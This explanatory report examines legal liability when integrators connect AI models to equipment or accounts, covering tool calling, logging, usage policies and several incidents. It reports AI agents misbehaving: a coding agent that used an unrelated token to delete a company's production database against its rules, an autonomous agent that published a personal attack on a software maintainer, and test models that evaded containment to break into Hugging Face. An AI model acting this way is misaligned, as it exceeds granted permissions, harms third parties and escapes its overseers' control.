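# Who is responsible when outsiders give an AI system powers its developer never authorized

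## How an outsider connects an AI model to equipment or accounts

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a company has trained on large amounts of data so that it can respond to requests on almost any subject. It mostly produces text, but a programmer can write software that reads the text and acts on it, by opening a valve, paying an invoice or deleting records from a database. The company that trained the model does not have to be involved and often never learns of the connection. If someone is then harmed, the loss could fall on the company that trained the model, whoever made the connection, whoever put the system to use, the maker of the equipment, or the victim. Lawyers use the rules of contract, agency and tort (the law of compensation for harm outside any contract), along with statutes, to decide who should bear it.

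### The scalded tenant

An invented case can test those rules. A *developer*, the company that trained a model and supplies it, sells access to that model over the internet. Its terms forbid safety-critical control, meaning the control of equipment whose failure can injure people. A contractor buys access anyway and connects the model to the hot-water controller of an apartment building. The contractor is the *integrator*, the person or firm that connects a model's outputs to something that acts on them. The building's owner approved the project and runs the building with the finished system, so the owner is the *deployer*, the person or firm that uses the system in its own activity. Another company made the controller, which accepts any temperature that software sends it. The model sets the water too hot, and the water scalds a tenant, whose loss comes to $1,000,000.

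Everyone except the tenant, who only turned on a tap, can blame somebody else. The developer can point to its terms, the contractor to the owner's approval, and the owner to the contractor it hired for its skill. The controller's maker can point out that the command came from other people's software. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents from the think tank Interface, calls this the "many hands problem". Different firms handle different stages of a system, so the injured person may struggle to prove that any one firm's conduct caused the harm.

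### From text to action

Programmers call the technique *tool use* or *function calling*. A tool is an operation that software can carry out at the model's request, such as looking up a price or changing a setting. The *actuator* is whatever finally turns the model's output into an effect, such as a motor, a valve, a payment account or a command that deletes data. The *harness* is the software between the model and the actuator. It passes information to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and lets it continue. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, divides this process into five steps, which would run roughly as follows for the contractor's hot-water system.

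1. The harness sends the model a request, together with a description of the tool. The contractor wrote that description: a name (say, "set_water_temperature"), a sentence on what the tool does, and the value it needs, which here is a number of degrees.
2. The model returns a structured request, which consists of the tool's name and a value, for example 75 degrees Celsius.
3. The harness reads the name and the number and sends the command to the controller. To get in, it uses a *credential*: a password, key or token that lets software act on an account or device.
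4. The harness sends the result back to the model, for instance a line of text confirming the new setting.
5. The model returns a closing message or another tool request. If it returns another request, the loop goes round again.

Only the third step affects the water, and it runs on the contractor's side. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, but the great majority of tool traffic goes to operations that customers have written themselves. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* labels the execution step "your responsibility", meaning the programmer's.

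Connecting a model to equipment takes very little code. *Function calling with FunctionGemma*, a tutorial for a programming library, includes a tool for setting a thermostat. The tool has a one-line description and takes one value, the temperature in Celsius. Whoever writes the code behind the tool decides whether it just displays that value on a screen or sends it to a boiler.

The model converts the user's request into specific settings. In Google's guide, the user asks for the lights at "a romantic level", and the model returns a warm colour and a brightness of 25, a number no human chose. A building owner who asks for comfortably hot water likewise leaves the model to choose the temperature, and a bad value there would do more damage than a bad brightness setting.

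Programmers can narrow the gap by specifying which values a model can use. Google's example has a brightness scale from 0 to 100 and a list of three colours. OpenAI advises integrators to design tools so that a model cannot express an invalid request, and it offers a "strict" setting that holds the model to the declared format. But a request in a valid format can still be dangerous, since a format that only requires a number accepts 75 as well as 45. A maximum is more reliable if it is set in the harness, which can refuse to pass on anything higher, or in the controller itself. In the invented case, neither the contractor nor the controller's maker had set one in either place.

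### What the developer can see

How much of this reaches the developer depends on whose computers run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes arrangements ranging from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose *weights* (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. Three arrangements matter for a connection like the contractor's.

| Step | Developer hosts the model | A cloud company hosts it | Integrator runs downloaded weights |
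|---|---|---|---|
| Harness describes the tool | Developer receives the description | Cloud company receives it | Developer receives nothing |
| Model returns a request | Developer's servers produce it | Cloud company's servers produce it | Developer receives nothing |
| Harness carries out the request | Developer sees nothing | Neither company sees anything | Developer sees nothing |
| Harness reports the result | Developer receives whatever text the harness sends | Cloud company receives that text | Developer receives nothing |

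Even the first column gives the developer limited information. According to Anthropic's guide, the model receives a tool's description and the result it returns, but never its code. The developer could learn a good deal about the customer's business from the name "set_water_temperature", but almost nothing if the contractor had named the same tool "update_value".

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn about customers' use of a model it hosts. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool requests from customers' traffic and had Claude score each one for risk and independence. Nearly half came from software engineering. Some groups of requests concerned physical danger, such as moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories and responding to fires. Some of these may have been tests or simulations, and the researchers could not tell which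 were real. When a customer's system ordered a financial trade, they could not tell whether anyone executed it. They also could not reliably link separate requests into one session or see whether a person later reviewed the output. To protect privacy, they left out groups that involved too few customers, so a single contractor who connected the model to a boiler would not have appeared in the results.

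Records also expire. OpenAI's *Your data* describes the company's abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses. By default OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers with OpenAI's approval can keep their content out of these logs. A tenant's lawyer who writes to the developer three months after an accident may therefore find that no record of the prompts or responses remains.

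Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, but by default none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled procedure, for instance after an automated system has flagged possible harm. A developer could therefore store evidence of a dangerous connection without any of its staff knowing about it. The technical facts do not settle whether a court should treat that developer as knowing about the danger.

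Amazon's cloud service is an example of the middle column. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the service does not currently share customers' prompts and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to the newest Claude models, so Amazon keeps the prompts and outputs for those models for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but Anthropic does not receive them.

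Once an integrator has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw that copy or cut off the integrator's access to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer hosting a model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its policies, but that such central monitoring is generally not possible for downloaded models. The developer can publish safety filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what others can then do without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, including building the model into an agent with access to tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), reaches the same view from an industry perspective, as one of the two organisations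 behind it, Z.AI, develops models itself. It adds that even companies that host their models have only a narrow view of what customers do with them.

### What "never authorized" can mean

People use "never authorized" for three situations that have different legal consequences. In the scalding case, the developer had forbidden the use. A well-known allegation of this kind involves Meta's downloadable models, whose licence prohibited military applications. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites their alleged military use as proof that legal terms offer little practical protection once the weights are public. Such a ban can still matter a great deal later, when the parties argue about who must pay.

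Sometimes the developer never considered the use. Suppose a hobbyist connects a model to a pottery kiln. The developer neither approved nor prohibited this, because it did not think of kilns when it wrote its terms. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that AI companies may resist liability because they cannot anticipate how customers will deploy their systems and so cannot quantify the risk.

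A developer may also have allowed a general kind of use without knowing of the particular instance. Google's guide lists "controlling smart home devices" as a use of function calling. An integrator who reads it and connects a model to a heater is doing something Google has publicly described, subject to any further conditions in Google's terms, even though Google does not know about that particular connection. A developer in that position would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen such a connection.

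An *unsanctioned connection* is a link between a model and an actuator that the developer forbade, or that it never considered and did not know about. The kiln meets this definition, but the heater does not. Many real connections will be borderline. For example, a thermostat in one flat looks like a smart home device and the boiler for sixty flats looks like safety-critical control, but the code for both could be identical.

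### Whose permission

The developer is also only one of the people whose permission might matter. The developer can decide whether to allow a particular use of its model, and the actuator's owner can decide whether to let software operate it. The person whom the system might injure can accept or decline the risk, but only if someone asks them.

Someone can easily have one of these permissions without the others. The contractor in the scalding case had the building owner's approval but not the developer's. The tenant had agreed to rent a flat with hot water, but nobody asked whether a language model could set the water's temperature. If an employee connects a properly licensed model to the company's production database, using a password issued for other work, only the employer has grounds for complaint. The hobbyist owns the kiln and, if it stands alone in a shed, is the only person at risk,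 so only the developer's permission is in doubt.

The controller accepts commands from anyone who presents the right key, so a working credential does not show that the owner agreed to that use.

Unlike these cases, the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, involved no outsider, so it falls outside this category. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had trained the models, was running them itself and had reduced their safeguards for the test. No contractor was involved, so there is no question of whether OpenAI had authorized someone else's connection.

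### Contract, negligence, strict liability and agency

A contract is a set of promises that courts will enforce between the people who made them. The contracts in the scalding case are the developer's terms with the contractor, the contractor's agreement with the owner, and the tenant's lease. The ban on safety-critical control binds the contractor, who accepted it in return for access, but not the tenant, who never saw it, and the developer cannot use it to waive the claims of people outside the contract. The parties to a contract can decide who pays among themselves, for example through an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's liability. Gabison and Xian favour such arrangements between AI companies and their customers, but they point out that legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable. Until then, the two sides don't know how much liability they are dividing.

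Negligence is carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty of care, even if the two had no contract. Interface's brief describes the usual test, which is whether the defendant acted as a reasonably prudent person would have acted in the same position, and whether such a person could have foreseen this type of harm. To judge what was reasonable, courts look at industry standards, research, official guidance and existing legal requirements. The injured person normally has to prove both the lack of care and its link to the injury, although lawmakers and courts sometimes ease that burden where the facts are highly technical. Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI because, as Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI*, the harmful sequence may be one that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Some scholars reply that courts should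 ask the broader question of whether anyone could have predicted that a model would sometimes send a wrong number, rather than whether anyone could have predicted 75 degrees on a given morning. Yao accepts that this helps to establish that a duty existed, but does not think it tells a court how to divide the fault among several parties.

Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even if they took every reasonable care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to defective products, which are more relevant here. The American rules, as Gabison and Xian summarise them, recognise three kinds of defect: a manufacturing fault in a particular item, an unsafe design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The victim can bring a claim against any firm in the supply chain. If the complaint is about an AI model's design, courts may ask whether a safer alternative existed, which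 brings the inquiry close to negligence. Software also resembles both a product and a service, and claims over services usually depend on whether the provider took reasonable care. Whether a court treats the model as a product or a service can therefore determine what the tenant has to prove.

Programmers call an AI system that acts through tools an "agent", but in law an *agent* is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. Gabison and Xian stress that both sides must agree and that present AI systems cannot genuinely do so. On that view, the model that set the water temperature was not a legal agent, though the people and firms around it may well have been agents or principals. A principal is liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise one. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer can also be liable for wrongs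 that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This liability does not ordinarily cover wrongs by an independent contractor. To tell an employee from a contractor, courts look at the agreement and at how much control the hiring party actually exercised, so it would matter whether the building's owner had directed how the contractor did the work or had simply ordered a working hot-water system.

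## Establishing who made the connection and who permitted it

The rules of contract, tort and agency depend on facts that the parties may dispute. In the scalding case, the contractor may insist that the owner wanted hotter water, and the owner may reply that nobody mentioned a language model. Before applying any law, an investigator therefore has to establish who wrote the connecting code, whose credential the software used, what that credential allowed, who set the model's instructions, who could have stopped the act, and who knew about the connection.

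### Six questions and the records that answer them

| Question | Most useful records | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the connecting code? | The harness's code, its history of changes, and the tool descriptions | Integrator |
| Whose credential did the software use? | The actuator's log of incoming requests, and the file that held the credential | Actuator's maker or host; integrator |
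| What did the credential allow? | The token's permission settings, and the screen on which someone created it | Whoever issued the credential |
| Who set the instructions? | The system prompt (standing instructions that the harness sends with each request) and users' messages | Integrator and deployer; for a limited time, a developer that hosts the model |
| Who could have stopped the act? | Approval settings, limits in the harness and the actuator, and alerts | Each firm, for its own part |
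| Who knew? | Emails, contracts, support requests and abuse reports | Every party |

No single firm holds all the evidence needed to establish who made the connection and who permitted it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after an accident involving an AI system that acts through tools. They need the complete inputs and outputs of the model and, separately, of the software around it (the harness), because a fault in the harness can look like a fault in the model. For example, a coding system may fail to fix a bug because its harness never passed on the full error message. Investigators also need to know each tool's state before and after the accident and how the AI system got access to it. A user or the developer may have supplied a credential, or the system may have created its own account.

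In the scalding case, the contractor's code and tool description would show who built the link. The controller's log, if it keeps one, would show whose key came with the command. The credential set no temperature limit, because the controller accepts any temperature. The readings the harness sent to the model may matter more. If the harness reported cold water when the water was already hot, the model's request was a reasonable response to bad data, and the fault lies in the contractor's code. The emails between contractor and owner would show whether the owner had approved a language model that picks the temperature or only "a smart heating upgrade".

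Yao proposes four further questions about the harmful step, which investigators can answer from a good log. Did a person set a general goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or tool requests connect that goal to the harmful step? Did the step fall within the permissions someone had granted? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without anyone confirming it, for instance because it was irreversible or affected an outsider? Yao applies these questions to the step rather than the whole incident because a system can begin with authorized work and end up doing something else. In the scalding case, the answer to all four is yes. The owner wanted hot water, the model raised the temperature to provide it, the controller permitted any setting, and nobody confirmed a change that could burn a tenant.

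Logs may be missing or lack the detail needed to answer such questions. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept material for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies, but this does not help when a violation goes undetected. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that where the law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, the provisions do not specify any fields for tool requests or for tasks that one system hands to another. Six months may also pass before anyone notices a problem that built up gradually. Yao proposes letting courts hold a missing or selective log against whoever controlled the logging. For an unsanctioned connection, that would usually be the integrator, who wrote the harness and decided what it recorded.

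### What remains when the model ran on a local machine

If the integrator ran downloaded weights, the integrator's own computer is the main source of records. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested how much such a computer retains. He installed three popular programs for running downloaded models on Windows and Linux, entered ten prompts in each, shut the machines down and searched the disks.

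The results depended heavily on the program. LM Studio, which has a graphical interface, had saved all ten prompts and all the responses, with times and the model's name. Ollama had saved every prompt typed at its command line but none of the responses. A third program, llama.cpp, left traces only in the operating system's history of typed commands, which included any prompt the user had put in the command that started the program. Prompts typed after the program started had existed only in the computer's working memory, which is lost at shutdown, and Murtuza recovered none of them from the disk.

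A harness sends its requests through the interface that these programs offer to other software, not through the command line, so Ollama's history file omits them. Ollama's server log can show when the requests arrived, but it may contain their full text only if someone had switched on detailed logging. LM Studio is more helpful here too, because it keeps a separate store of every request, including those from scripts. If the contractor in the scalding case had used Ollama with its ordinary settings, an investigator could probably prove which model was running that morning, but not what the harness had asked it.

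The integrator can also delete or alter all of these files, and no outside company has a copy to compare them with. Murtuza assumed a suspect who took no advanced steps to hide evidence, and tested workstations rather than the servers a business might use to run a model. Still, running the model locally affects some of the six questions much more than others. The developer never held the harness's code, the credential or the actuator's own log, so these remain just as available. An investigator mainly loses the independent record of what the harness sent to the model and what the model returned.

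### The voice-controlled rifle

In January 2025 a video of a motorised rifle that obeyed spoken commands spread online. Its builder, an engineer who goes by STS 3D, told ChatGPT that he was under attack from the front left and front right and asked it to respond. The rifle turned and fired at the nearby walls. Tangermann, in *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull*, wrote that the shots appeared to be blanks, and ZME Science said they were. Neither report mentions an injury.

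The engineer used OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live conversation with a model that can hear and speak. It gave the rifle a cheerful voice and a way to interpret his commands. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the interface also returned directions that the machine could follow. But Tangermann found it unclear exactly how the engineer had integrated the API. The model may have returned precise angles and firing orders, or little more than "left" and "right", which the engineer's own software then turned into movements. The harness's code and tool descriptions would settle this, but he has not published them, as far as these accounts show.

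The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The company told the technology site Futurism that it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and had told the engineer to stop before Futurism got in touch. Tangermann's follow-up, *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, repeated that statement. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had viewed the video, but the company statement it quoted does not mention one. OpenAI may therefore have detected the rifle in its customer's traffic, or an employee may have seen the public video. If the video was the source, the case is poor evidence that a developer can detect such connections, since most integrators do not post videos of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* dates the reports to 9 January 2025, but none of the coverage gives the date OpenAI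 first knew.

The engineer built the machine, ran it and gave the orders, so he was both integrator and deployer. OpenAI called him "the developer" in its statement, which is the usual word for a programmer who builds on its services. Its policies forbade using those services for weapons, so the connection was clearly unsanctioned. OpenAI could stop him by cutting off his access, though Gizmodo noted that many open models could do the same job.

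### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its systems for testing. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A cloud company called Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command. This deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

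Nobody at PocketOS had written code to connect Claude to that database. Cursor's harness could run commands on the computer where the token was stored, and Claude wrote the command that used the token to make the connection. An investigator would therefore have to ask who had made the harness and the token available to the model.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web addresses. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete production data, and that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists narrower tokens that Railway already offered, including one limited to a single project and, optionally, to a single environment within it. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest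 access available. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

So Railway had narrower tokens, and Crane was wrong to call every token a master key. But he also complained that customers could not limit a token to one kind of operation, and none of the tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited to web addresses. A saved copy of the screen PocketOS used to create the token would be better evidence than either man's account.

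Three companies could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token off the computer. *Here we go again* (2026), an article in the AI Incident Database, quotes Crane as later admitting, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Railway could have delayed the deletion. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same action, but the older interface that the agent used carried it out at once. Cursor could have required a person's approval, and Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. He also points to an incident in December 2025, when a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ignored an instruction to stop. The incident is relevant to what Cursor knew, but the bug was in a feature called Plan Mode, and Crane does not say that PocketOS was using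 it.

According to Crane, the agent carried out the deletion even though both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive steps that nobody had asked for. When he asked why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) used the same word, in quotation marks. The reply is weak evidence because the model produced it afterwards, in answer to a question that assumed it was at fault. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts does not always match the process behind the action. The command, the token and the written rules are much better evidence of what happened.

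The size of the loss changed within days. Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

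Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters such as the failure of a data centre. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had spread to the customer's backups in a way that made them look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also changed the older interface to give customers 48 hours to reverse any deletion, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. An investigator who had stopped at Crane's first post would have recorded three months of lost data. After the recovery, the loss was several days of disruption and the work of repairing it. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote the post, so it is also a possible claimant's account.

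The PocketOS case probably did not involve an unsanctioned connection. The company was using a coding agent to work on code, which is what Cursor sells it for, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic had forbidden this or would have been surprised by it. Railway was also encouraging customers to connect agents to its service. The agent lacked permission from PocketOS itself, which had let it work on the company's test systems but had never asked it to delete anything.

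### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Willison (2026) recounts that the proposal was plainly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. An AI agent named MJ Rathbun was behind the account. It ran on OpenClaw, software that starts a model on a schedule, gives it a lasting memory and lets it act through online accounts.

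Shambaugh had no access to the agent's logs, so he used GitHub's public records. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into that 59-hour stretch. No person works like that, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether somebody had told the software to retaliate.

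Several days later the operator, the person running the agent, came forward anonymously. Shambaugh relays the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), in the AI Incident Database. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. It had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator supervised it mostly through messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment, usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

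The agent's standing instructions, kept in a file called SOUL.md, were to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be "an asshole". OpenClaw invites an agent to edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. A dated history of the file would show whether a person or the software had written them. Shambaugh had asked for one. The operator supplied the file's text, but Shambaugh still had no activity logs beyond GitHub's.

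He estimated the odds of three explanations. He put the chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction at 75%, citing the speed of the research, the factual errors typical of a model, and the apology that the agent published in the same stretch of activity. He gave 20% to the possibility that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, since the operator was anonymous, could have invented the whole statement and had waited to come forward. He gave the remaining 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. He was the target of the attack, but he set out the evidence both for and against his favoured explanation. He also thought that the exact answer mattered less than people supposed, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. But it matters to a court, which would treat an operator who ordered the attack differently from one who failed to supervise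 the agent.

Yao divides the same case into stages. The operator authorized the agent to fix bugs, answer comments and write a blog. The agent then responded to a rejection by writing a personal attack, which it published without anyone reviewing it. If the operator's account is true, only the first stage has a clear human author.

The developers knew even less, because the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The published accounts do not identify the model that wrote the attack. An investigator would first have to find out which companies were involved, then ask each for its share of the prompts. The connection itself was ordinary, since people routinely let models post code and text online. The case is therefore probably a permitted use that went wrong or, if the operator ordered the attack, a deliberate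 misuse of an ordinary connection. That judgment is less certain than the one about PocketOS because it depends on the terms of unnamed companies.

### Home-built insulin systems

People were connecting software to equipment without the maker's approval long before language models could. Beginning in 2013, people with type 1 diabetes and their families built systems that adjust insulin automatically. A sensor measures glucose, a program calculates the dose, and an insulin pump delivers it. The three main systems had around 1,500 users in 2019, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. The pumps and sensors were commercial products, but volunteers published the programs for free, without any regulator's approval. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* explains that users of Loop, one popular program, have to build the app themselves before it can connect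 to the pump and sensor by Bluetooth.

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against such combinations after receiving a report that one patient had needed medical treatment for an insulin overdose. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) describes what happened. An authorized sensor sent its signal to an unauthorized device, which used an unauthorized formula to convert the signal into a glucose value. That value went to an unauthorized dosing system, which received repeated false high readings and gave too much insulin. The FDA could not tell whether the conversion had produced wrong values or the dosing software had misread the signal.

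In the reported overdose, the FDA described the glucose monitor as illegally marketed and the dosing system as unauthorized. *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) blurred this a little by stressing that the parts of home-built systems are generally approved individually but not tested together, which may be true of most such systems. Someone apparently sold this patient a part that should not have been on the market, so an investigator would want to trace the seller and not treat the patient as the only person who made the connection.

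The pump makers had generally not intended their pumps for this use, and they would probably dispute liability on that ground. But *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law* observes that certain makers knowingly left their communication protocols open, which allowed patients' software to control the pumps. A maker that did so cannot easily claim that the connection surprised it. The controller's maker in the scalding case could face a similar argument if it knew that customers were sending its product commands from AI models.

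In contrast to the rifle case, the volunteers who wrote the dosing programs wanted people to connect them to pumps, but the pumps' makers had not agreed. The FDA later cleared a version of Loop from Tidepool, a non-profit company that was working with makers of pumps and sensors. By then, a known organisation had submitted the program for review under its own name.

### Sorting the cases

Of the three AI cases, only the rifle clearly involves an unsanctioned connection. The scalding case belongs with it because the developer had forbidden the use in both. In the PocketOS and maintainer cases, the developers had probably allowed the general use, and the dispute is about what the software did with access that someone else had given it. A claimant in those two cases gains little by proving that the developer never authorized the particular act, since the developer had no authority over PocketOS's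 database or the operator's blog. The insulin systems are the closest older equivalent of an unsanctioned connection, and the pump's maker is in the developer's position there.

| Case | Who connected | Who permitted | Who knew | Who bore the loss | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle, January 2025 | STS 3D | STS 3D only; OpenAI's policies forbade it | STS 3D; OpenAI from an unknown date | No injury reported; STS 3D lost his access | Unsanctioned connection |
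| PocketOS, April 2026 | The model, through Cursor's harness, with a token that PocketOS had stored | PocketOS allowed the coding work but not the deletion | PocketOS knew of the agent and the token, but by its account not of the token's full power | PocketOS and its rental customers, mainly in disruption | Probably a permitted use that went wrong |
| Maintainer, February 2026 | Anonymous operator, through OpenClaw | Operator allowed the blog but denies approving the post | Operator knew of the set-up; no developer saw all of it | Shambaugh, in reputation and time | Probably a permitted use that went wrong |
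| Insulin overdose, reported 2019 | Patient, with at least one illegally marketed part | Patient; the FDA had not authorized the combination | Patient; some pump makers knew their protocols were open | Patient | Older equivalent of an unsanctioned connection |

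## Reading the developer's terms and how they are enforced

In both the rifle case and the scalding case, the developer had forbidden the connection. How much the ban matters depends on its wording, its date and who agreed to it. Developers usually divide their rules between a main contract, which covers payment, suspension and liability, and an *acceptable use policy*, which lists forbidden or conditional uses. The main contract makes the policy binding on the customer. An investigator needs the versions of both that applied on the day of the accident.

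### Four sets of terms

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Google's current *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), for programmers who use its Gemini models, took effect on 23 March.

The main contracts are older. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's current business agreement is dated 1 January 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas, limits what a customer can recover to twelve months' payments. It replaced a May 2025 agreement that set the same limit and specified what customers must cover. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models, dates from 5 April 2025 and has its own acceptable use policy.

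| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Forbids developing, buying or using them | Forbids designing, testing or operating them, including fire control | Leaves this to a separate policy on prohibited uses | Forbids weapons development and military use |
| Safety-critical control | Forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review | Allows it with human control and independent safety limits | Forbids it for models that can control robots | Forbids operating critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery |
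| High-stakes decisions | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was used | Forbids clinical use and medical advice | Forbids unlicensed professional practice |
| Agents acting for users | Applies the rule on high-stakes actions | Makes users ensure that their agents comply | Makes the customer solely responsible for agents' actions | Has no separate rule |
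| Responsibility for outputs | Customer (May 2025 agreement) | Customer must judge whether they suit the use | Customer | User assumes the risk |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims over violations, the customer's applications or its content (May 2025 agreement) | Claims over policy violations or the customer's inputs | None here, but Google's general API terms also apply | Claims over the user's use or distribution |
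| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnities | None here, but Google's general API terms also apply | No fixed sum; excludes lost profits and indirect losses |

The companies differ most on equipment that can injure people. Google and Meta forbid broad categories of use, while Anthropic permits dangerous equipment under conditions that resemble an engineer's checklist. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced these controls in October. A year earlier, Anthropic had told customers that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. A contractor who installed a boiler system in 2025 therefore worked under different rules from one who did so in late November 2026. Anthropic's contract also bars retroactive changes to its terms.

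The new conditions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone, for instance by striking them or running a heating element at a dangerous level. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person steps in, or the connection to Anthropic's service fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any limits needed for safety, such as temperature limits.

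In the scalding case, the contractor breaches the ban on safety-critical control, but these real terms would leave more room for argument. The contractor would have broken Anthropic's conditions, because nothing independent of the model limited the temperature. Anthropic's exemption for household devices would not help, since it covers only devices with built-in safety limits whose worst outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas include housing and "product safety components". A shared boiler could fall under either, but the contractor might reply that OpenAI meant decisions about tenancies and parts of manufactured goods. Google's ban covers models that can control "robots or other robotic hardware", and the contractor would deny that a boiler is a robot. Under Meta's policy, the dispute would be over whether the boiler is heavy machinery. If the contractor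 were found in breach, the developer could cut off its access and might be able to make the contractor cover the tenant's claim, but the breach alone would not defeat that claim.

### What a term can do

One clause may do several jobs, and each job helps the developer against different people.

A term can limit the permission that the developer gives. Anthropic lets customers use its services "subject to these Terms", so a customer who breaks them is using the service in a way Anthropic never allowed. A developer that offers its weights for download may also want to sue for copyright infringement. American courts distinguish a condition, which limits the permission to copy, from an ordinary promise about how to behave. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed a programmer to sue for infringement when someone ignored the conditions of his free software licence. In *MDY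 v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court added that the forbidden conduct must also involve something copyright controls, such as copying. If a licensee used the model to run a boiler and overheated the water, the developer might have only a contract claim, because overheating water is not copying. Copyright also may not protect weights at all, because an automated process produces them.

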